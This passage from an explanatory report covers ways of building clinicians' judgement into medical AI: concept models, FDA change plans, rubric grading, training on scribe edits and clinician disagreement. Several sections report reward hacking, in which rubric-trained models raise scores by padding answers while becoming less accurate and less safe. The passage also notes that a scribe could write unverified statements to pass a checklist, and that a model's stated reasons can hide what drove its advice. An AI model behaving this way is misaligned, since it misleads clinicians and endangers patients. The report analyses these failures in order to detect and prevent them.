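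The first model had an AUROC of only 0.60. The team saw that the default instructions had told the agent to look for characteristics of the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. They told the agent to consider both and to prefer specific concepts to broad ones. The anaesthesiologist also suggested examples, such as how long the operation would take and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The second model reached 0.70. Its new concepts included minimally invasive surgery, which lowered the predicted risk.

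The team then worried that two clinicians might answer a vague question differently, so they required each question to include examples. "High-risk surgery" became "major or high-risk" surgery, "e.g., major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500mL". The anaesthesiologist also suspected that medicines taken at home might matter, so the agent looked for those. The final model, which reached 0.73, had no concept devoted to medicines.

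The researchers also scored the models on patients from a later period, April to December 2024:

| Model | AUROC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUROC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30 concepts listed once, without revision | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Existing risk score for general surgery | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |

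The large gain in round 2 held up on the later patients, but the small gain in round 3 did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that precise questions improved the predictions by making the answers less variable, but the results on the later patients do not support this. Precise questions might still help different clinicians give the same answers, which was the reason for the change, but the study gives no figures on that.

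### Did the feedback improve the models?

In the head-injury study, the AUROCs of rounds 1 and 2 are not strictly comparable, because the team removed patients between rounds. The drop from 0.92 to 0.90 could reflect a worse model, a harder group of patients, or both. The researchers would have to score the first model on the remaining patients to separate these explanations.

An appendix comes closer to doing this by setting each model's cut-off so that the model finds roughly 90% of the injured children, then reporting how many uninjured children it correctly clears. The first model, which has the highest AUROC, would raise false alarms for 52 of every 100 uninjured children, and the fourth for 19. All the reported rates correspond to whole numbers out of 187 children, so the researchers probably scored every model on the same group. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval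 for the share of uninjured children cleared runs from 15% to 91% for the first model and from 55% to 88% for the fourth.

PECARN, the rule that doctors most often use to decide which children to scan, had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.91 for the final HACHI model. This comparison favors HACHI, because PECARN was designed to miss almost no injuries rather than to rank children by risk, and HACHI was trained on this hospital's own patients.

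A fairer comparison was with a model built from a single list of concepts that was never revised. For head injuries, the researchers combined the factors that PECARN's designers had considered with suggestions from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. This model scored 0.88. In the kidney study, a model built from OpenEvidence's list alone did as well as HACHI's second-round model on the earlier patients but much worse on the later ones. The lists stood in for one-time advice from a clinician, and no real clinician took part in the comparison.

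None of the comparisons isolates the effect of human feedback. Feng and colleagues argue that a fully automated process would have missed the leakage, the writing-style shortcut and the gap between campuses. Letting the agent search for longer within a round did not significantly improve results on the validation patients, so extra searching alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But they never gave the agent three or four rounds with a second language model as the reviewer, and a strong current model might well object to "brain bleed" if asked to look for leakage.

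The study also can't separate the doctors' contribution from the data scientists'. Anyone who calculated the score by campus would have found the gap, and the kidney team's most valuable remark partly corrected a restriction in the researchers' default instructions. The teams changed several things at once between most rounds, so it is unclear which remark produced which gain.

Each project had only one team, all from the same institution, and the doctors on both teams are among the study's authors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might not have reached the same performance or concepts. The agent's choices also vary from run to run, so a proper test would give several teams the same first model and compare their final models with those from repeated runs without a team.

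Each round took the team about one to two hours of reviewing and commenting, or roughly three to eight hours for a whole project. That time is easy to justify if the review finds that a quarter of the injured children in the data already had a diagnosis, regardless of how the AUROC changes.

### Why repeated looks inflate a score

Each round of revision gives the team another chance to pick a model that was merely lucky. Suppose four versions of a model are equally good, and each would be right for 70% of all patients. On 100 validation patients, chance alone might give them these results:

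| Version | Correct on 100 validation patients | Expected on 100 new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 69 | 70 |
| 4 | 75 | 70 |

The team keeps version 4 and reports 75%, although the model has not improved. This overestimate grows with the number of versions. If their errors are independent, the best of ten such versions will score about 77% on average, and the best of 50 about 80%. Successive versions of a real model share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

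Under HACHI's instructions, the agent proposes at least six candidate questions each time, so ten repetitions mean 60 or more comparisons on the validation patients in a single run. Between rounds, a web page also shows the team the score on a held-out test set and the patients the model got wrong, so the team's next remarks may fit the peculiarities of those patients.

A fresh test set solves this because any chance advantage version 4 had on the first 100 patients does not carry over to new ones. The researchers can set some patients aside at the start or collect later ones, as the kidney team did, but they must finish revising the model before they test it on those patients. If they see the result and then change the model again, those patients become validation patients and the researchers need another test set.

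On the later kidney patients, the final model scored slightly higher than before (0.76 against 0.73), so there is no sign that reuse had seriously inflated its earlier score. The head-injury study reports no such test. The improvement it reports at Mission Bay is especially uncertain because the team chose the change after seeing the low score there.

### Changing a model after approval

Revision becomes harder once a company sells the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. A company can avoid repeated submissions by including a *predetermined change control plan* in an application. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December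 2024 version. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without asking again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August version of the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission. FDA officials stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are voluntary.

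In the 2024 version, the FDA gives an invented example of software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the company can release it. But if the model can also predict instability before it starts, the company can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan did not cover it.

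In that version, the FDA also advises companies that plan to reuse test data to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Companies should keep test data away from the people developing the model, and should generally take it from several sites that supplied no training data. HACHI's two projects would not meet the standard on sites, since all their data came from one medical centre.

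The agency also wants companies to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. Otherwise a model could lose one percentage point of accuracy at each of five updates, pass every comparison with the previous version, and end up five points worse. If a new version misses a target the company set in advance, and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and not release the change.

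Such a plan suits retraining on new patients better than open-ended feedback. A company has to list specific changes in advance, but the head-injury team didn't know before round 1 that it would want to exclude transferred children. A company could plan to reweight its hospitals whenever their scores differ by a set amount, or describe how it will collect and check clinicians' everyday corrections for retraining. Acting on a remark like "consider the operation as well as the patient" means adding inputs that nobody had foreseen, which would probably require a new submission. Companies therefore have good reason to hold the exploratory rounds before they apply.

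Few companies use these plans so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI devices did not have one. The rules may also change. In August 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

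Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to use HACHI to build models for their own patients. How the law should treat such models is less settled. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants them neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

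## Criteria and corrections for generated text

The doctors who worked with HACHI could review the whole model because it consisted of five or ten weighted yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that answers patients' questions, or a program that drafts a visit note from a recorded conversation, has no such list. Either can use anything in its input and word its output in many ways. Clinicians therefore judge the text itself, either by writing criteria for a good answer or by correcting a draft before they sign it.

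### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, each worth points. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. The users are either clinicians or members of the public. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties helped build HealthBench, and that physicians wrote its more than 48,000 criteria. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets.

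Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all the criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{positive points available}}$$

Suppose the invented spine patient, now at home, reports a swollen, sore calf and asks whether it can wait until next week's check-up. A model replies that these symptoms can be a sign of a blood clot, that a doctor should examine the calf today, and that massaging it may ease the soreness in the meantime.

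| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | 10 | yes | 10 |
| Says to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness | 8 | no | 0 |
| Mentions a possible blood clot | 7 | yes | 7 |
| Uses plain language | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends massaging the leg | −8 | yes | −8 |

The answer earns 14 of 30 points, or 47%. It would have scored 73% if it had either mentioned the ambulance or left out the massage. Massaging a leg that may contain a clot is dangerous because part of the clot could break off and reach the lungs. An answer that includes the massage can therefore get the same total score as one that doesn't.

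Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians split in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench's data for checking the grader, where at least two physicians judged each case. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Different graders can give the same model very different HealthBench scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared OpenAI's published results for its open model gpt-oss-120b, graded by GPT-4.1, with scores from two other graders. Gemma-4-31B scored the model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored it 16.3 points higher. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader.

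### Where current models stand

By April 2025, OpenAI's models scored higher on HealthBench than physicians' own answers. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the test adjusts its scores for answer length because length can influence an automatic grader.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the April 2026 results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT set up for clinicians and 48.1 without that setup. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, and physicians 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and could search the web. Developers have since released stronger models.

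*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) notes that OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it. About a third of the cases came from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This selection should have hurt the models more than the physicians, so it probably doesn't explain the models' lead. A more serious concern is that the criteria may miss dangerous mistakes.

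### Errors the criteria miss

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used another model to add one error to each of a set of answers written by OpenAI's o3, such as a wrong dose or a treatment unsafe for that patient, and left the rest unchanged. The researchers then scored both versions with the same rubric and grader. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

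A tie between the original and altered answers was the most common result. On HealthBench, the chance that the original answer outscored the altered one, counting ties as half, was 0.599, compared with 0.5 for guessing. HealthBench Professional did little better than guessing. It has about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover a given error.

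On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. The rubrics were especially bad at catching wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, although the reviewers strongly agreed that such errors matter. A physician writing criteria can foresee that a model might fail to send someone to hospital, but not every wrong number it might produce. In the calf example, an answer that told the patient to stop a prescribed blood thinner would lose no points for it, because no criterion mentions it. The model's 15-point lead over physicians on HealthBench Professional therefore shows that it met more of the criteria, but not that it made fewer dangerous mistakes.

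Farrow and colleagues tried adding a criterion for each known type of error. With these criteria, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. They also tried software that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each one. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, the software flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

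### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers can also train a model to score well on a rubric. The two studies below use the same procedure:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question.
2. A grader scores each answer against the rubric.
3. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.
4. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

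Yang and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\hat r$ measures how far the answer's score is above or below the group's average. The KL penalty measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

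Suppose a model writes four answers to the calf question. They score 47%, 73%, 73% and 100%, so the average is 73%. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, but doesn't change how likely the two in the middle are. If one of those two recommends massaging the leg, training does nothing to discourage that advice.

Training a model to imitate good answers may not improve its answers to new questions. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to fit HealthBench's criteria. The model's score rose from 41% to about 52% on the 3,000 questions used in training, but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 others.

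### Criteria revised by doctors

Lyu and colleagues then built their own rubrics. They took 7,034 medical questions from public collections in which people compare two chatbots' answers. For each question, three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria that fitted the majority's choice. One physician suggested changes and another checked the result, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

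The project involved 111 physicians and cost $15,173 for 632 hours of work. If those hours cover every step, they come to a little over five minutes per question for three comparisons, a review and a check, so the physicians can't have done much rewriting.

To cover more questions without more physician time, the researchers grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 reusable principles. Each applies to a level of urgency, a kind of uncertainty, a type of user or one of 21 tasks. For example, when only a physical examination could settle a serious question, the model should state this and avoid a definite diagnosis. The researchers then used GPT-5.1 to classify another 16,872 questions, look up the principles that applied to each and turn them into criteria.

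The table shows how Qwen3-4B, a small model, performed after training with each kind of rubric. HealthBench Hard is a harder part of HealthBench, and the last two columns come from a separate medical test, LLMEval-Med.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
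| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Written from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Most of the gain on the hard questions came from GPT-5.1's drafts, which raised the score by 16 points. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on those questions and about four on HealthBench as a whole. But the drafts already reflected the physicians' choice of the better answer, so these comparisons leave out part of their contribution.

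Lyu and colleagues suggest that the physicians' revisions made the model more consistent on safety, for example in sending urgent cases to hospital, but the model scored lower on the safety test with the revised criteria (81.7) than with the drafts (85.3). The researchers describe the gains in reasoning as inconsistent and think the training mainly makes answers more helpful and safer.

Training on the larger set of questions raised the HealthBench Hard score of a bigger model, Qwen3-30B, from 15.0 to 33.4. This was higher than o3's score of 31.6 but lower than the 34.7 of Baichuan-M2, a specialised medical model. An automatic grader assigned these scores, so they measure how well the models met written criteria, not whether doctors would prefer their answers.

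### Reusing existing criteria

Yang and colleagues reduced the cost further by reusing criteria from HealthBench. They selected those for tasks involving health data, such as interpreting laboratory results or writing notes, and used software to group criteria with similar meanings. For example, a criterion penalising invented patient details might be grouped with one penalising invented laboratory results, because both concern fabrication. After checking the groups by hand, they wrote 29 general criteria.

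For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 on average. An answer gains one point for each criterion it meets, or loses one if the criterion describes a fault. The researchers used the total as a training reward and compared it with three cheap alternatives: a single instruction to follow the user's request, five fixed criteria, and criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. They tested every model against criteria written by people.

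Health-SCORE beat all three alternatives, and on new health-data questions it did about as well as training on the physicians' original criteria. It also did best on a Chinese test of clinical safety and effectiveness, which has its own criteria, so the benefit wasn't limited to HealthBench. But the researchers trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

Selecting the relevant criteria raised scores. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on the health-data questions with selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29. GPT-5, which the researchers did not train, scored 0.597 with the selected criteria in its prompt and 0.486 with all of them.

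The low cost depends on work that physicians had already done for HealthBench. The experiment shows that the physicians' criteria can apply to questions they never saw, but a hospital that wants criteria for a new task would still need clinicians to write some first. Giving every criterion the same weight loses part of the physicians' judgement, because an invented laboratory result lowers the score only as much as a minor fault does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

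### Higher scores without better answers

Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained on a rubric may neglect whatever the rubric doesn't measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence of this from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rubrics as the reward. In comparisons of answer quality, the trained model consistently won on completeness but fell below parity on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety in every run. The declines were steeper when a weaker grader supplied the reward.

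Most criteria reward an answer for including something. In HealthBench, about 76% of criteria check that something is present and 23% check that something is absent. A model that adds another possible diagnosis, warning or test will meet more criteria, and it usually loses nothing if the addition is wrong or irrelevant. But a patient who has to find "see a doctor today" among twelve other suggestions may be worse off.

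Developers could add criteria for length and factual errors, but Farrow and colleagues' results suggest that they won't think of every error. A safer check is to have clinicians who have not seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training. If they don't prefer the new answers, the higher score probably came from learning the rubric.

### What a clinician's edit means

Writing criteria is extra work for clinicians, but those who use an AI scribe, a program that drafts a note from the recorded visit, already correct drafts as part of their job. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, show how training a model on these corrections can make its drafts worse, even though each corrected note is an example of what the clinician wanted.

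Suppose a model drafts the spine patient's discharge summary from the nurses' notes, and the surgeon makes three changes. Jeong and colleagues would classify each change by whether it affects clinical content, whether the model's input supports it (*grounded* or *ungrounded*), and whether most clinicians would make it (*global*) or it reflects one clinician's preference (*personal*).

| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Global or personal? |
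|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "walked unaided" to "walked with one nurse", as a nurse had written | yes | yes | global |
| Adds "wound clean and dry", which the surgeon saw but nobody recorded | yes | no | global |
| Turns the paragraphs into bullet points | no | does not apply | personal |

The statement about the wound is true, and the surgeon was right to add it. But a model trained on many such summaries learns to write "wound clean and dry" when nothing in its input mentions the wound, and will do so even for a patient whose wound nobody has examined. The bullet points are harmless, but training on them would teach the model one surgeon's style, much as a predictive model might learn Dr K's template.

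Jeong and colleagues looked for ungrounded edits in clinicians' corrections to notes that an AI scribe had drafted for 30,000 real visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one such edit. Software flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 visits and confirmed 80% of the flags, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. With only 20 visits reviewed, the true share could plausibly be from a third to just over half. It could be higher if the software missed some notes with ungrounded edits, because the calculation corrects only for false alarms.

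### Training on raw and filtered edits

The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a dataset that other researchers can study. They took 5,821 hospital stays from a public collection and had three small models draft the section of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. The edits are simulated, but the facts they add come from the clinicians' summaries.

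Eleven nurse practitioners checked a sample of 25 edits, with three judging each edit. They found all 25 reasonable: 21 agreed with the clinician's summary, and the other four didn't change the clinical content.

GPT-5.5 then classified every edit, and the researchers reversed the ungrounded ones. They trained each model on either the raw edited summaries or the filtered ones. The table gives the results for two of the models. Overlap measures how well the medical terms in a model's summary match those in the clinician's. Support is the share of the summary's claims that the patient's earlier notes back up. Accuracy is an automatic rating from 1 to 5.

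| Model and training | Overlap | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, raw edits | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 0.230 | 0.864 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, raw edits | 0.359 | 0.799 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ungrounded edits removed | 0.355 | 0.876 | 3.2 |

Training on raw edits increased the summaries' overlap with the clinicians' own but added many unsupported claims. Filtering the edits kept nearly all the gain in overlap and avoided most or all of the unsupported claims that the raw edits had added. A hospital that measured only overlap would have chosen the less accurate model trained on raw edits.

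Nurse practitioners compared summaries from ten hospital stays and reached a similar conclusion. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, they found the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

The filter has to catch most of the ungrounded edits to work well. When the researchers removed a random half of the edits GPT-5.5 had identified as ungrounded, Qwen's accuracy rose from 1.9 to only 2.4, compared with 3.3 when they removed all of them. The result also depends on the filtering model. Qwen's accuracy reached 2.9 when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5.

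Removing personal edits as well is harder to justify. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous in only 16. When the researchers removed personal edits too, the summaries were less well supported than the untrained model's in four of ten cases, compared with one of ten when they removed only the ungrounded edits.

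Real edits may have weaker effects, both good and bad, than the simulated ones. The simulated edits nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, and a busy doctor would probably change much less. Some edits may also have looked ungrounded only because the public collection lacks some of the patients' notes.

Ungrounded edits are still informative, even though they make poor training examples. If surgeons keep adding the state of the wound, the model needs that information in its input. The hospital could ask them to describe the wound aloud while the scribe is recording.

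### From complaints to a checklist

Users of a scribe can also comment on a note without correcting it. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, used data from more than 21,000 visits in which clinicians had written comments on an AI-drafted note and rated it from one to five stars. The researchers turned the comments into yes-or-no questions about the note's diagnosis and plan section, such as "Are follow-up plans and timelines specified for each problem?"

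A language model read the comments in batches and proposed questions. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped questions that did not apply to every visit. To test whether an automatic grader could apply each remaining question, they rewrote ten good notes so that the notes should fail it, and they dropped the question if the grader missed too many of the failures. From the rest, they chose 25 that together covered as many different complaints as possible.

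For comparison, a language model wrote a ten-question checklist without seeing any comments. Across 109 pairs of notes that clinical experts had compared, the notes they preferred scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the comparison checklist. The feedback checklist also detected repeated sentences and shuffled text, while the comparison checklist did not.

The comments may not explain all of the improvement, because a checklist of 25 questions can detect more faults than a checklist of ten. The short checklist already covered 97.8% of the complaints, compared with 98.8% for the long one. Zhou and colleagues also report that their questions predicted star ratings more accurately (70% against 62%). But that test matched the questions to the clinicians' written comments, not to the notes, so it shows that the questions sort complaints well, but not that they can identify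 bad notes.

A note can also score well on a checklist for containing a statement, whether or not the statement is true. One example question is whether the note documents that the patient understood and agreed with the plan. A model trained to pass the checklist could write that sentence in every note, unless the grader also checked the recording.

### Right answers for unacceptable reasons

Even with better criteria and edits, a rubric would still score one answer to one question, and even a careful clinician can't tell from a single answer which patterns produced it.

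Suppose two models both tell a patient with a sore calf to see a doctor today. One bases its advice on the swelling and the recent surgery. The other bases it partly on the tidy spelling, and would give less urgent advice for the same symptoms in a message full of typos. A rubric that scores only the advice gives both models full marks, and if that rubric is also the training reward, training will reinforce both equally.

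Requiring the model to explain its output doesn't solve this, because it can give the swelling as a plausible reason even if the spelling changed the output.

To expose the pattern, researchers have to change the input and compare the answers, as in the paired notes for predictive models and the MIT study of patients' messages. For generated text, a clinician might write pairs like these:

| Change to the input | What should happen to the text |
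|---|---|
| Add typos or extra spaces to the patient's message | The advice stays equally urgent |
| Change the patient's sex where it has no medical bearing | The advice stays the same |
| Add asthma to a description of a patient with pneumonia | The advice does not become less urgent |
| Delete "likely home tomorrow" from the notes | The model's own assessment of recovery stays the same |
| Change "walked to the door" to "could not stand" | A recommendation to go home that cited the walking changes |
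| Delete the only mention of the wound from the notes | "Wound clean and dry" disappears from the summary |

The first four pairs test for patterns that a clinician has ruled out. The fifth tests whether the reason the model gives affects its recommendation. The last would catch a model that describes the wound without getting the description from the notes, a habit that training on ungrounded edits can create.

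As in the MIT study, the researchers should collect more than one answer to each version. Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor the same day in 45 of 50 answers to the original calf message, but in only 30 of 50 answers to the version with typos. That drop from 90% to 60% is too large to be random variation between answers. The researchers should compare the answers one criterion at a time, because a longer answer to the second message could earn enough points on other criteria to keep the total unchanged.

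Farrow and colleagues mention a related study that rewrote HealthBench questions until a model failed a criterion it had previously met. The failure is evidence of an unacceptable pattern only if the correct answer stayed the same. The physicians who write a rubric can judge this well, since they have just worked out what the answer should contain. They could write an altered version of the question at the same time, and the same criteria would apply to both versions whenever the correct answer is unchanged.

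## When clinicians disagree or are wrong

Clinicians may disagree whatever method is used to put their judgement into a model. When a physician alters a test question, for example, a second physician may disagree about whether the correct answer is still the same. If two surgeons strike different lines out of the same note, an engineer has to follow one of them, combine their answers or find out why they differ. The engineer may never notice a mistake if both surgeons wrongly strike out the same line.

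### Measuring agreement

Suppose two surgeons each sort ten inputs from the spine notes into acceptable and unacceptable:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A: unacceptable | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They agree on seven inputs out of ten, but luck would produce some of that agreement. Surgeon A accepts 70% of the inputs and surgeon B accepts 60%. If both gave their verdicts at random at those rates, they would both accept an input 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and both reject it 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), so they would agree 54% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

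$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}=\frac{0.70-0.54}{1-0.54}=0.35$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two people.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every input is acceptable. If two surgeons each reject a different one of ten inputs, they agree on the other eight, or 80%. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is −0.11. Researchers who ask clinicians to review a list of mostly sensible inputs should therefore report the percentage agreement alongside kappa and examine the inputs on which the clinicians disagreed.

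### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) measured how disagreement between clinicians affects models trained on tabular data. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 hourly snapshots of patients from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). Each snapshot gave the patient's blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings.

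On the Glasgow data, Fleiss' kappa was 0.383. The researchers then ran all 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from a hospital in Bern, half from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the hour before a patient died. Across pairs of models, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255, which the researchers class as minimal agreement. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those about to die (0.267).

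The models also relied on different inputs. To rate a patient as stable, one consultant's model depended mainly on the dose of noradrenaline, another's on the oxygen concentration, and a third's on both. A hospital that picks one of these consultants to label its data is also choosing which patterns its model will learn, although nobody has discussed them.

Carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement. Two of the consultants gave labels that a model could reproduce well, so each was probably following a consistent rule. But one put 3% of the snapshots in the middle category and the other put 37% there, and their models agreed poorly in Bern (kappa 0.27).

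The results in Bern may exaggerate how far these consultants would differ at the bedside. With only 60 training cases, a few different labels can change a model a lot, and most of the models predicted poorly. The study also didn't test whether consultants would label the same snapshot the same way twice, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from slips. Low agreement is common elsewhere in medicine, though. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing certain breast abnormalities.

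### Four causes and their remedies

Two surgeons reviewing the spine notes might disagree for any of these reasons:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One surgeon strikes out "home tomorrow" in nine notes and overlooks it in the tenth | Training in the task, with some notes repeated to check consistency |
| Missing information | One assumes the prediction is for surgeons, the other that it is for a bed manager | More context |
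| Different practice | One works where patients get up on the evening of surgery, the other where they stay in bed until morning | Local models |
| Different values | One would let the model use the fact that a patient lives alone, and the other considers that unfair | Open deliberation |

A remedy for the wrong cause of disagreement can fail or do harm. Training could lead the two surgeons with different routines to give the same answer about walking, but that answer would be wrong at one of their hospitals. Extra context cannot settle whether it is fair to use the fact that someone lives alone.

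Clinicians need training in the annotation task as well as medical training. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study in which clinical annotators who read chest X-ray reports to identify pneumonia agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.085). In their own study, missing information may have affected the consultants' judgments. Each patient snapshot covered one hour, but intensive care doctors told the researchers that they usually consider how a patient has changed over the previous five to ten hours.

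Research on biased language in notes illustrates the other causes. Before a hospital could stop a model from learning words that belittle patients, someone would have to decide which words those are, and researchers have no agreed definition of biased language. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) define it by the emotional response a passage provokes, which can be stigmatizing, privileging or neutral. Four people with medical or nursing backgrounds rated 62 terms from earlier studies, with invented examples to guide them. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a term was stigmatizing, but only 48% on whether it was privileging.

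Three clinicians then labelled passages from real notes that contained the terms. They agreed closely on the 100 passages that all three labelled (0.86 on a coefficient similar to kappa). Seeing each word in its sentence probably helped, since "compliance" can refer to a patient taking medicine as told or to the stretchiness of a lung. But the clinicians also had instructions that fixed the label in many cases, such as counting any term in a template as neutral, so the study does not show how much the context helped.

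A model trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.96 on maternity notes from New York but below 0.70 on discharge summaries from Boston. Landi and colleagues conclude that such models need to be adapted to each specialty and institution. Both the hospital and the specialty changed, so it is unclear which mattered more. All three annotators were clinicians, and patients might well find a passage insulting that clinicians consider neutral. That would be a difference in values, like the disagreement over race in the kidney equation, which went to a panel that included patients.

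### Combining judgements

Even after applying these remedies, researchers usually have to turn several answers into one.

A majority vote is the easiest way to settle a disagreement, but it discards the size of the majority and the reasons behind each vote. In the prostate cancer survey, three clinicians out of five were enough to put a direction forward for discussion, and a vote alone would have treated that the same as five out of five. The outvoted clinician may, for example, be the only one who knows that staff enter a certain code after discharge.

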